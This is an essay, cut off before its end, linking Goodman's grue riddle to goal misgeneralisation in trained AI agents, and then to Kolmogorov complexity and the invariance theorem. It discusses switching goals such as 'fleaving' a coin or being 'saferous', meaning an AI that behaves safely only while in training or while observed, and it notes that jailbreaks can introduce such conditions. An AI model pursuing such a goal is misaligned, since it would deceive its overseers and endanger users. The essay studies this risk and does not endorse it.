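# Goodman's grue problem and the simplicity of learned goals

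## The riddle of grue and the goals that training leaves open

The new riddle of induction concerns which generalisations a body of evidence supports. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in a 1946 article and gave it its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word, "grue". For decades it was mainly a puzzle for philosophers of science, but machine learning researchers now face similar questions, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) observes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. A system learns from a limited set of situations and then has to act in others, and its training data usually fit several goals it might have learned. People who try to predict which goal it will learn often expect the simplest one that fits. Goodman's riddle challenges this expectation because it suggests that a goal is simple or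 complicated only relative to a language.

### Green, grue and bleen

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past experience of nourishing bread does not logically guarantee that the next loaf will nourish. Goodman took it as given that people generalise, and asked why they generalise in some ways and not in others. One piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son gives hardly any support to the claim that every man in the room is. Both inferences go from "some As are B" to "all As are B". Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if people may reasonably extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he wanted to know what makes a predicate projectible.

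Grue shows how hard this is. Pick some future time t. Then:

- A thing is *grue* if someone first observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if someone first observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is green.

Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is green, and people saw all of them before t. So every one of them is grue as well. Stone for stone, the evidence for "all emeralds are green" is also evidence for "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses disagree about the first emerald to come to light after t, which should be green on the first and blue on the second. (No stone has to change colour at t. An emerald already in a museum is grue because it is green and someone has seen it, and it stays green.)

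The natural reaction is that grue is a cheat. Its definition mentions a time and the word "green" doesn't, so why not ban predicates that mention times? Goodman's rejoinder is that the complaint depends on where one starts. Imagine people who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words. An English speaker who wanted to teach them "green" and "blue" would have to say:

- A thing is *green* if someone first observes it before t and it is grue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is bleen.
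- A thing is *blue* if someone first observes it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody observes it before t and it is grue.

These definitions are correct. A green stone is grue if someone observes it before t and bleen if nobody does, so the new definition counts it as green either way. A blue stone is bleen if observed before t and grue if not, so the definition excludes it. For people who start from "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.

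Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, stresses that swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout turns the first pair of definitions into the second, word for word. Any objection to grue that rests only on the form of the definitions therefore applies equally to green. Insisting that two green stones are the same in a way that two grue stones may not be doesn't help, because the grue things are all grue, and Neth, in *Goodman's New Riddle of Induction Explained in Words of One Syllable*, asks why that isn't also a way of being the same.

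Appealing to Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts, does not help either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that Goodman could answer that "simple" and "complicated" depend on the language. Marcus Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, makes the same point about a slightly different version of grue, in which things do turn from green to blue. The ordinary hypothesis seems simpler until someone takes grue and bleen as predicates, which makes the rival hypothesis simpler. Goodman's own solution was to prefer predicates that are better entrenched, meaning that they have a longer record of successful use.

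### The same trick with a coin

Now suppose that designers train an agent to play a video game in which it should pick up a coin. The goal they want it to acquire is the *intended objective*, "fetch the coin". An opposite goal is "leave the coin". No agent can do both, just as no stone is green and blue all over. For the switching condition, in place of "observed before t", take "in training". Two new verbs then do the work of grue and bleen:

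- To *fleave* the coin is to fetch it in training and leave it otherwise.
- To *leatch* the coin is to leave it in training and fetch it otherwise.

An agent that earned its reward by picking up the coin in every training level has both fetched and fleaved it every time. A speaker who started with the new verbs could use them to define the old ones: to fetch is to fleave in training and leatch otherwise, and to leave is to leatch in training and fleave otherwise.

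| Goal | In training | Outside training | In the fetch/leave vocabulary | In the fleave/leatch vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | picks up coin | picks up coin | fetch | fleave in training, otherwise leatch |
| Leave | leaves coin | leaves coin | leave | leatch in training, otherwise fleave |
| Fleave | picks up coin | leaves coin | fetch in training, otherwise leave | fleave |
| Leatch | leaves coin | picks up coin | leave in training, otherwise fetch | leatch |

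Simple arithmetic explains why the table is so regular. Let a = 0 when the agent picks up the coin and a = 1 when it leaves it, and let e = 0 in training and e = 1 outside. The second vocabulary in effect uses b = a + e, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Adding e again gives back a, so the same operation translates in both directions. The fetching goal is "a is always 0" in the first notation and "b always equals e" in the second. The fleaving goal is "a always equals e" in the first and "b is always 0" in the second. Each goal is a constant in one notation and a copy of the switching condition in the other, and nothing in the algebra marks either notation as the original.

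The switching condition can be more concrete than "training". In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) let E stand for any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the system. They define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Developers who reward safe answers during training therefore reward saferous answers in exactly the same cases. They add that most jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a language model to drop its restrictions, can count as ways of introducing such an E.

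### Many goals fit, and the vocabulary decides which is short

The riddle contains two lessons that are easy to confuse. The first is *underdetermination*, which means that the data fit many hypotheses, or many goals. Norton thinks this lesson was not new, because Hume and others had taught it long before Goodman. The second, which Norton thinks was new, is the symmetry between the two sets of definitions, or *translation symmetry*. A change of vocabulary changes which goal is short to state, but not the goals themselves or the behaviour they call for.

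Underdetermination is a matter of counting. Ebtekar and colleagues take functions that assign to each whole number from 0 to 18 another number in the same range. Suppose a learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does 0 go to? About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they split evenly over the 19 possible answers. This is a small case of what theorists call a No Free Lunch theorem: if every function that fits counts equally, the data say nothing at all about the cases outside them. Most people would still guess that each number goes to itself, or y = x. But the rule

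y = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with the result reduced to its remainder on division by 19, also fits. It sends 0 to 9, and it disagrees with the first rule on every input except the three observed ones.

The second rule, which corresponds to grue in this example, looks very contrived when outputs are recorded as y, but by translation symmetry it looks simple in another notation. Someone could instead record outputs as z = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The subtracted term is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the data are identical in both notations. In the new notation, the contrived rule becomes z = x, while the natural rule becomes z = x − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

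In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define precisely how training can underdetermine a goal. They represent a goal as a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a policy as a rule for choosing actions. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Their lemma supposes that the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a goal that calls for very different behaviour elsewhere, and that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. The method may then return an agent that competently pursues the other goal in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that perfect performance in training is no evidence for one of the two goals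 over the other.

More data help with the first lesson much more than with the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that trained on levels where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. If that place was the right-hand end of the level, the agent might have learned "go to the right-hand end". This is a *proxy*, a different goal that agrees with the intended objective on all or nearly all of the training situations, and it is the kind of rival that engineers worry about. If they move the coin in many of the training levels, the proxy no longer earns full reward. Fleaving the coin still does, because the new levels are also training levels and the agent can fetch the coin in them too.

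A second difference matters more for arguments about simplicity. "Go to the right-hand end" is short in plain English and needs no invented verb or switching condition, so it would be strange to call it gruesome. Friedl and colleagues give another example. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to give the correct label, or to give the label that the engineer would give. Both goals can be stated in a few words, but they call for different labels on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

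So dismissing grue as a philosopher's toy does not settle the problem for realistic proxies, which are, if anything, more exposed to the second lesson. Fleaving looks simpler than fetching only in a vocabulary that no human uses. But "fetch the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are already close in simplicity, and a modest change of language, say from one with a ready-made word for coins to one with a ready-made word for directions, could reverse their order.

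### Why predictions appeal to simplicity

People still think they can predict what a system will learn because real training methods are not indifferent in the way that Friedl and colleagues' lemma supposes. Every learner that generalises has an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Since the data alone can't settle which goal will emerge, any prediction has to include a claim about that bias. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario project about advanced AI, faces this problem. It notes that many possible proxies would earn high reward in training, but grants that the intended goals would too, and asks why one of those wouldn't emerge instead. The answer matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically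 different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

Simplicity is the usual candidate for the missing bias. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a chapter of an online introduction to AI alignment, imagines a chatbot with a component that learns to predict how much reward people will give a reply. It argues that if two functions predict reward about equally well, the component will more likely learn the one that is simpler for neural networks. The chapter then compares honesty with a rival, "say what the user believes is true". Both require comparing the reply with a set of beliefs, either the system's or the user's, so they look similarly complex and simplicity doesn't favor honesty. The rival predicts reward better, because people sometimes reward pleasing mistakes. The chapter also warns that what is simple for a network to learn probably differs from what seems simple to a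 person, so that "love", though a short word, may be very complicated for a machine to value.

That warning is Goodman's point in a practical setting. Measuring how simple a goal is requires a *description language*, a system of codes for writing goals and measuring their length. English is one, the fleave/leatch vocabulary is another, and a programming language is a third. Ebtekar and colleagues note that length depends on the language, and that any set of prior preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity. If a learner starts by giving a hypothesis probability p, one can assign that hypothesis a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. A learner that starts with a probability of 1/2 for fleaving and 1/1024 for fetching then has a code of 1 bit for fleaving and 10 bits for fetching, and one can truthfully say that it prefers the simpler goal. So the claim that a system will learn the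 simplest goal that fits rules out nothing unless the description language is also specified.

The good track record of ordinary simplicity does not by itself justify relying on it, because that would be another generalisation from observed cases to unobserved ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to sequences of learning problems. If nothing favours some sequences over others, the problems already solved leave every possible next problem equally open. A track record therefore supports a bias only for someone who already favours some sequences over others.

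There is still a fact about what a particular system will do. A given network and training procedure have a definite inductive bias, which researchers can in principle discover. The dispute is over whether such biases are explained by a *representation-free* simplicity, meaning one that holds under every admissible choice of description language, architecture and elementary features for encoding inputs. For example, is "fetch the coin" simpler in this sense than "fleave the coin" or "go to the right-hand end"?

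The answer depends largely on which languages count as "admissible". If every conceivable language counts, the answer is no, because for any goal someone can make up a language that has a one-letter name for it. Anyone who believes that simplicity is objective therefore needs a reason to exclude some languages. As Neth points out, people who like grue more than green must not be able to use the same reason to show that they were right all along.

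## Green and grue: what might make one predicate privileged

Neth's requirement is hard to meet, because most contrasts that favour green have a matching contrast that favours grue. Philosophers have looked for an exception in the history of language, evolved psychology, the structure of the world, causation, geometry and the limits of measurement. Few of them claim that green is privileged over grue under every description. They usually choose one description, or a family of them, and give a reason for the choice, so most of the argument is about whether that reason is good.

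### Past use and inherited similarity

Goodman argued that "green" is privileged over "grue" because of how people have used the two predicates. His theory of *entrenchment*, in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, starts with hypotheses that have some support, no known counterexamples and some cases still to check. When two such hypotheses conflict, the one with the much better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A predicate becomes more entrenched each time people actually project it. Predicates that apply to exactly the same things are equally entrenched, so the French "vert" is as well entrenched as "green". "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue" because people have long projected it, while nobody has seriously projected "grue".

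This makes the answer depend on which predicates people happened to project. In a community that had always projected grue, grue would be the entrenched predicate. Goodman accepted this because he thought a category's rightness comes from its entrenchment, not the other way round. The circularity did not worry him either, because he saw no reason to demand more of induction than of deduction. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) explains that, in Goodman's view, people justify the rules of deduction by checking them against the deductions they accept, and justify particular deductions by checking them against the rules.

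A more damaging objection is that entrenchment gives wrong answers about which scientific theories to prefer. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that an old theory with many ad hoc corrections is better entrenched than a new theory that is simple and accurate, yet scientists rightly drop the old one. He also doubts that anyone can measure entrenchment, and asks whether an experiment he can repeat at home thousands of times a day counts for as much as one at the physics laboratory CERN that took twenty years to prepare.

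The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain why people project green at all. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he argued that projectible predicates pick out kinds, that kinds rest on similarity, and that people are born with a sense of which things are similar. A passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) describes this sense as an animal endowment. Insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for people's simple predictions to succeed, Quine thought natural selection had presumably produced it. The sense changes as a person matures, and in science, similarity based on theory replaces the similarity people feel.

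All of our ancestors lived before t, so natural selection could not have favoured sorting by green over sorting by grue. A creature that sorted berries by grueness would have eaten the same berries as its green-sorting cousins and left just as many descendants. One can reply that evolution had no reason to make colour vision depend on the date. The philosopher Richard Swinburne made a related point in 1968, that a person can see that something is green without knowing the date. A biologist could check that eyes have no mechanism for tracking the date. But to conclude that they will work the same way after t, the biologist has to project some predicate, and the grue speaker will project a different one. This would not have troubled Quine much, because he wanted to explain induction from within science, without a firmer foundation. His proposal fixes one representation, the one that evolution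 gave us and science later revised, on the grounds of its past success.

### Properties that the world supplies

Some philosophers want a standard that doesn't depend on what people say or feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, a kind is natural if it corresponds to a grouping that does not depend on humans, and the chemical elements are the usual examples. David Lewis developed a graded version in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that a few properties, likely including mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that physics aims to find them. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these few have to be. Green would need a long and messy definition, and grue would be less natural still because it would need that definition, another for blue, and a date.

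Lewis thus accepts that simplicity depends on a description language, and he holds that the world determines which language is the right one. If he is right, people who start from grue and bleen have made a mistake, even if nothing in their experience so far could show it. Speaks notes that this reply concerns the properties themselves and not how anyone defines the words, so it also avoids the symmetry between the two sets of definitions.

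But nobody can observe which properties are natural. Physicists arrive at mass and charge by choosing among theories that fit the data, partly for their simplicity in the vocabulary physicists already have. A physicist who started with grue-like predicates could use the same method and arrive at a different list. Scorzato finds it very hard to explain why "quark" should be more natural than many grue-like concepts, unless the reason is that quarks appear in our best theories. That reason is circular if naturalness is supposed to help us choose those theories. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero is willing to identify a kind's naturalness with just its degree of projectibility. This removes the gap between the two notions, but then naturalness can't explain why green is projectible.

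There may also be no single ranking of predicates by naturalness. The philosopher Ian Hacking reads Goodman as holding that all we can say in general is that some kinds are relevant for particular purposes. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, grants that facts about nature may make a kind relevant. But biologists can classify organisms by form and function or by evolutionary history, and he asks which of these would make a classification natural. Someone asking which of two goals is more natural may face the same question.

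### If nobody had looked

In his 1975 article "Grue", the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that grue is a respectable predicate and that the fault lies in the inference. Suppose every lobster I have seen was red, but all of them were cooked, and I know that cooking turns lobsters red. I shouldn't conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red. Jackson therefore added a condition to the simple rule of induction. From "every F that people have examined is G", we may infer that other Fs are G only if the examined ones would still have been G had nobody examined them.

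An emerald in a museum would still have been green if nobody had ever looked at it. But it would not have been grue, because an unobserved stone has to be blue to be grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, counts appealing to this difference among the most popular answers to the puzzle, and names Peter Godfrey-Smith as another philosopher who has developed a version of this answer.

The proposal relies on causal facts, which gives it an advantage over entrenchment. If there is a fact about whether an unexamined emerald would have reflected the same light, translating that fact into grue and bleen does not change it, so the condition itself is representation-free.

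We cannot check this fact directly, because we cannot observe an unobserved emerald. Our knowledge of minerals and light makes us confident that the museum piece would have been green even if nobody had looked at it, but we got that knowledge by projecting ordinary predicates. A determined grue speaker will insist that the stone would still have been grue, and therefore blue. The condition also needs adjusting for the version of grue in which stones change colour at t, because observation plays no part in that version. We then have to ask what the stones would have looked like at a later date, which is close to the original question.

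### Shapes and instruments

In a 1990 article, the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts occupy regions of a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size and time. He defined a natural property as a convex region, meaning that if two points belong to it, so does every point between them.

To see how grue fails, suppose hue runs from 0 to 20, with green below 10 and blue above it. A stone of hue 5 first seen ten years before t and a stone of hue 19 first seen two years after t are both grue. The stone halfway between them has hue 12 and is first seen four years before t. It is blue and seen before t, so it is bleen rather than grue. Green has no such gaps, because any stone between two green stones is green.

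Goodman's trick also works on geometry. A stone's "grhue" is its hue if someone first sees it before t, and 20 minus its hue otherwise. On a chart of grhue against time, the grue stones fill a single band from 0 to 10, and the green stones split into two blocks. Convexity can therefore privilege green over grue only if something else has already privileged hue over grhue. Gärdenfors relied largely on perception for his dimensions, which leads back to Quine.

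Scorzato wants measurement to determine the dimensions. He starts from a trick that is more general than grue. If we write each law of a theory in the form "something equals zero", square the left-hand sides and call their sum Ξ, we can state the whole theory as Ξ = 0, however complicated it is. If simplicity means having a short statement, all theories are then equally simple.

He answers that people can always write down Ξ but cannot always measure it. He postulates that a single direct measurement always yields a central value and a convex region of error around it. A thermometer may read "20 degrees, give or take one", but never "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take one", although someone might infer that by combining several readings.

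When someone measures an emerald at about time t, the colorimeter gives a small range of hues, all green, and the clock gives a small range of times on both sides of t. Together these ranges form one box. Translated into grue and bleen, the box breaks in two, because the stone is grue if the true time was before t and bleen if it was after. Grue speakers who want a single box can enlarge it, but then they allow combinations the instruments excluded, or shrink it, but then they claim more precision than the measurements support. They can also try to build a device that detects grue directly and just as precisely. Scorzato argues that this would take new physical laws and at least one additional observable quantity, because grue physicists also have to describe the things that stay green across t.

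This allows him to define *epistemic complexity*:

C(M) = the smallest length of the assumptions of M′, over all formulations M′ equivalent to M.

Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and make the same quantities measurable with the same precision. The formulation Ξ = 0 usually fails the second requirement. A theory that uses "grue" either loses accuracy, which makes it worse, or needs more symbols, which makes it more complex.

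Scorzato applies the idea to the Bielefeld conspiracy, a satirical theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its believers must assume that people rarely lie, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. They could shorten this assumption by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone but the supposed Bielefelders and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use the new word throughout science without losing accuracy, they would need to know whether each person in every survey had ever lived in Bielefeld, information that nobody records.

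Scorzato's proposal is the most careful of these. He concedes that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional, and that a theory has to assume which of its quantities people can measure directly. Scientists can test that assumption only along with the rest of the theory. His measure is therefore independent of wording but not of physics and instruments, so someone who disputed the physics could dispute the ranking. He wants to describe how scientists choose between theories, which he takes to be all that Goodman asked for, and he doesn't try to show that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

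### The cost of an awkward vocabulary

Aaronson approaches the riddle from computer science and does not claim to solve it. He compares grue to the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy in a programming language that has F but no multiplication. A sensible programmer would use F once to define multiplication and then forget about F. Aaronson agrees that there is a real problem about why F and grue go "against the grain of the world", but he thinks the problem is about the world and doesn't expect an analysis of language to resolve it.

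Complexity theory can distinguish the extra length that an awkward vocabulary adds to descriptions from the rate at which descriptions grow as learning problems get larger. People who have only grue and bleen can define green once and reuse the definition, so their descriptions become longer by a fixed amount, however long the hypothesis is. But when languages differ in expressive power, some descriptions may be exponentially longer in one than in the other, as when one allows expressions nested only two deep and the other allows any depth. Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the learning problem, and that it matters less as n grows.

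That is reassuring about large theories, but predicting the color of the next emerald is a small problem, and Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter there. It could also matter in a choice between two goals that each take five words to state. The invariance theorem limits how far program lengths can differ between programming languages, but it doesn't rule out that the choice of language matters in such small problems.

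Aaronson also discusses a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that comes close to a mathematical defence of Occam's razor. Suppose the true hypothesis belongs to a finite class H, and the learner sees m examples drawn independently from some fixed distribution. If

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. With about a million hypotheses, an error rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, roughly 2,080 examples are enough. The razor comes in because a smaller class allows shorter descriptions of its members and needs fewer examples.

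But the theorem requires the new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, which Aaronson regards as its most serious drawback. This keeps it from solving the grue problem, because both emerald hypotheses meet its conditions and it guarantees nothing about stones first seen after t. Fetching and fleaving the coin would both meet its conditions too.

### Putting the coin goals to the test

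Goodman's problem is about switching predicates, so most of these proposals do better against fleaving than against an ordinary proxy.

| Proposal | What does the privileging | Does it exclude "fleave the coin"? | Does it exclude "go to the right-hand end"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | past projection | yes, in the designers' practice | no |
| Innate similarity | evolved psychology | yes, by human standards | depends on the learner |
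| Natural properties | the world's structure | yes, if the elite is what we think | no, and may favour it |
| Jackson's condition | causal facts | only with the right comparison | yes, if someone moves the coin |
| Convex regions | geometry of a chosen space | yes | no |
| Epistemic complexity | measurement | usually | probably not |
| Aaronson's distinction | growth of description length | no | no |

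A predicate becomes entrenched through past use, and it is unclear whose use counts. The designers have talked about fetching all their lives and never about fleaving, but the agent does not share that history. If it starts from random settings and learns only from the game, its only history is its training, in which it fetched and fleaved the coin equally often.

A language model is closer to having a practice, because it learns from texts that people wrote. Those texts contain many examples of fetching, but also many of pupils who behave only while the teacher is in the room and drivers who slow down only for speed cameras. "Behave while someone is checking" is a switching goal, and people have projected it successfully for centuries. So entrenchment in human texts may count against fleaving the coin while leaving a goal like Ebtekar and colleagues' "saferous" with plenty of precedent.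 Entrenchment gives even less reason to reject the ordinary proxy, since "coin" and "right" are both thoroughly entrenched words.

Quine's account of similarity has a comparable gap, because a trained agent has no evolutionary past. What it treats as similar depends on its architecture and training. Like natural selection, training can act only on differences that show up while it is happening. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file from Stanford's AI laboratory, lists natural kinds among the philosophical problems that successful AI must evade rather than solve. That was reasonable advice for programmers who chose the categories themselves. But when a network forms its own categories, predicting its goal requires finding out what they are. Whether different networks form similar categories is an empirical question.

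By Lewis's standard, a predicate is more natural the shorter its definition in physical terms. Fleaving is therefore less natural than fetching, because its definition includes that of fetching and adds a clause about training. But the proxy goal of going right could well be more natural than the goal of getting the coin. "Right-hand end" is a matter of spatial position, which is close to physics, whereas a coin is a social artefact or, in a video game, a picture of one.

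Geometry does not separate the two goals either. Suppose a level is a line ten steps long, and a chart plots the coin's position on the horizontal axis and the agent's final position on the vertical axis. Fetching the coin is the diagonal, where the positions match, and going to the right-hand end is the horizontal line at ten. Both lines are convex. If the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, all of the training data lie where the lines cross.

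Fleaving fails the convexity test, partly because "leave the coin" is itself not convex. If the coin is at 5, agents that stop at 3 and 7 both leave it, but an agent that stops halfway between them fetches it. A rule against non-convex goals would therefore exclude plain avoidance as well as switching.

Scorzato's argument about split error boxes works only if the clock is imprecise. The designers usually have an exact record of which runs were training runs, so for them no error box splits, although fleaving still requires one more recorded quantity than fetching. The agent has no such record, so unless its inputs contain a reliable sign of training, it has to guess from what it sees, like someone sorting old emeralds with no labels. In the proxy case, people can measure the positions of coins and agents equally well, and both goals are short. Scorzato would discard the more complex of two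 equally accurate theories only if the difference in complexity exceeded the uncertainty in estimating it. By that rule, one would probably have to keep both goals.

Jackson's condition instead concerns what the designers may infer from the agent's behaviour. They have seen it pick up the coin in every training level, and they must ask whether it would still have done so if those levels had not been training levels. The matching question about emeralds is easy, because examining an emerald doesn't change its colour. For an agent, the answer depends on what else changes. Given the same inputs, settings and random choices, a network produces the same action whether or not anyone later uses the result to train it. In that narrow sense, every agent meets the condition, including one that fleaves by watching for signs of training. But inputs differ in real use, and if the comparison lets the signs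 of training vary too, the fleaving agent fails the condition, as it should. The designers therefore need to know which signs an agent might respond to before they can ask the right counterfactual question.

Jackson's condition is easier to apply to the ordinary proxy, because we can see that the suspect circumstance is the coin's location. The agent that went to the coin's old place would not have picked up the coin if it had been somewhere else during training. Its training record therefore never justified the inference that it would pick up coins in general, just as in the cooked lobster example. Jackson's condition can expose a proxy that entrenchment, convexity and probably epistemic complexity would not rule out, and nobody has to decide which goal is simpler. But it can't predict which goal training will produce, because someone has to move the coin and observe an agent that has already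 been trained.

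## Two programming languages that rank the same goals differently

Predicting what an agent will learn, rather than testing what it has learned, requires a measure of simplicity that can be applied in advance. The most general measure available is the length of a computer program, which applies to anything that can be written as a string of bits, including goals. A well-known theorem limits how much this measure depends on the choice of programming language, but two usable languages can still rank "fetch the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" in opposite orders of simplicity.

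### The length of the shortest program

Suppose that someone has written every goal as a string of bits, for example as the code of a function that scores how a level ends. Let M be a machine that reads a program, which is also a string of bits, and either prints a string or runs forever. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x on M is the length of the shortest program that makes M print x:

K_M(x) = the smallest length of any p such that M(p) = x.

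A string of a million zeros has low complexity on any ordinary machine, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because usually no program much shorter than the record can print it.

Some machines are useless as yardsticks. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, discusses one that merely copies its input. It can print every string there is, but it needs n bits to print n zeros, so it never registers that the zeros follow a pattern. What one wants is a *universal machine*, which can imitate every other machine. If U is universal, then for each machine V there is a fixed string t such that

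U(tp) = V(p) for every program p,

where tp means t followed by p. The string t works as an interpreter: put it in front of any program written for V, and U will run that program correctly.

The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c, whatever x is. The proof takes only a few lines, and the physicist Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a version of it. Let p be a shortest program for x on V, so that its length is K_V(x). Let t be the shortest interpreter that lets U run V's programs, and call its length c(V→U). Then U prints x when it reads tp. The shortest program for x on U may be shorter than tp but can't be longer, so

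K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(V→U).

Swapping the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c(U→V), and the theorem's c is the larger of the two constants. The constant doesn't grow with x because the interpreter is the same for every x.

### A codeword for the coin

Suppose that on U the coin goal has a complexity of 30 bits and the go-right goal 20. (The numbers are invented, but nothing depends on them.) Now build a machine V with two rules:

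- On input 0, V prints the coin goal.
- On input 1 followed by p, V does whatever U does on p.

V is universal because U is universal and V can simulate it with one extra bit. On V, the shortest program for the coin goal is 1 bit long. Any program that prints the go-right goal on V must consist of a 1 followed by a program that prints it on U, so the shortest is 21 bits long. The intended objective is therefore 20 bits simpler than the proxy on V, although it was 10 bits more complex on U.

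The invariance theorem still holds. The interpreter that makes V imitate U is the single bit 1. In the other direction, the inequality for the coin goal is 30 ≤ 1 + c(V→U), so the constant for translating from V to U must be at least 29 bits. The interpreter has to be that long because V has the coin goal built in, and a program that makes U imitate V has to supply it.

Müller uses the same construction to show how large the effect can be. He takes a string of a million random bits and a machine that prints it on input 0. When fed random bits, this machine prints the string with a probability of more than one half, compared with about 1 in 2^1,000,000 for a natural-looking machine.

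The same trick can put any finite list of n goals in any order. The builder reserves the codewords 0, 10, 110 and so on, each with one more 1 than the last, and assigns them to the goals in the order wanted. A run of n ones then means "run the rest on U". No codeword is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each one ends, and it is universal because it can still run everything that U runs. The shortest programs for the goals are 1, 2, 3, …, n bits long. The builder can also set the gaps between these lengths by skipping codewords, so that one goal takes 1 bit and the next takes a thousand.

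A machine W built like this might reserve 0 for fleaving the coin, 10 for going right and 110 for fetching the coin, and pass everything after 111 to U. If fleaving costs 45 bits on U, the three machines produce three different orders:

| Goal | Bits on U | Bits on V | Bits on W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the right-hand end | 20 | 21 | 2 |
| Fetch the coin | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Fleave the coin | 45 | 46 | 1 |

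The construction works for any finite list of things that a machine can print. For example, the list could contain different ways to divide a person's behaviour into a planner and a reward.

Every practical language has things written into it, so V and W aren't cheats merely because someone has written the answer into them. A language for designers of platform games might well have a one-word command for collecting an item and none for reaching the edge of the screen, and a language for programming robots might have the reverse. Allowing only languages that people can physically build doesn't exclude V either, since anyone who can build U can add one branch and one stored string.

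### What no choice of machine can change

A large enough gap does survive translation. Suppose goal A costs more than goal B on U. Moving to V can lower A's cost by at most c(V→U) and raise B's by at most c(U→V). So

K_V(A) − K_V(B) ≥ K_U(A) − K_U(B) − [c(V→U) + c(U→V)].

If the gap on U exceeds the sum of the two translation constants, A is also more complex on V. In the coin example, the constants add up to at least 30 bits and the gap was only 10, so the ranking was not guaranteed to hold on V. If the interpreter for V took 35 bits, the sum would be 36, and any two goals more than 36 bits apart on U would keep their order on V. This guarantee applies only to a particular pair of machines, because for any gap, someone can build another universal machine that closes it.

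Each language can also make only a limited number of goals simple. Counting the empty string, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 strings shorter than k bits, and each describes at most one goal. So in every language fewer than 2^k goals can have descriptions shorter than k bits. Out of 1,048,576 different goals, for example, at most 1,023 can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, which is less than one in a thousand. A language that gives some goals short descriptions therefore has to give most goals long ones, and even V's single codeword for the coin made the description of going right one bit longer. No machine can reverse the order of an infinite list of goals, because only finitely many goals can have descriptions below any given length.

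These facts about simplicity are representation-free in the sense that they hold on every universal machine, but they aren't about any particular goal. The limit implies that most goals are complex, but it doesn't determine whether fetching the coin is one of them.

The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, makes a similar distinction. He agrees with the common view that the invariance theorem gives Kolmogorov complexity a certain objectivity, in one precise sense. For two fixed machines and longer and longer beginnings of a sequence, the complexity per bit on one machine approaches that on the other, because a fixed constant divided by a growing length approaches zero. But if one fixes the sequence and then chooses the machines, he writes, the difference "can be literally anything". The usual presentation of the theorem encourages the first view, but comparing two goals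 requires the second, because the goals are given and do not get longer.

### When more data cannot decide

Defenders of program length have a good answer to some of this from the theory of prediction. In 1964 the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting any sequence of bits. If we feed a universal machine the results of fair coin tosses, a particular program of length k turns up with probability 2^(−k). The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the total probability of all the programs that make the machine print something starting with x, leaving out any that extend another program on the list. Strings with short programs therefore get high probabilities. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next bit by comparing the prior of x followed by 0 with the prior of x followed by 1.

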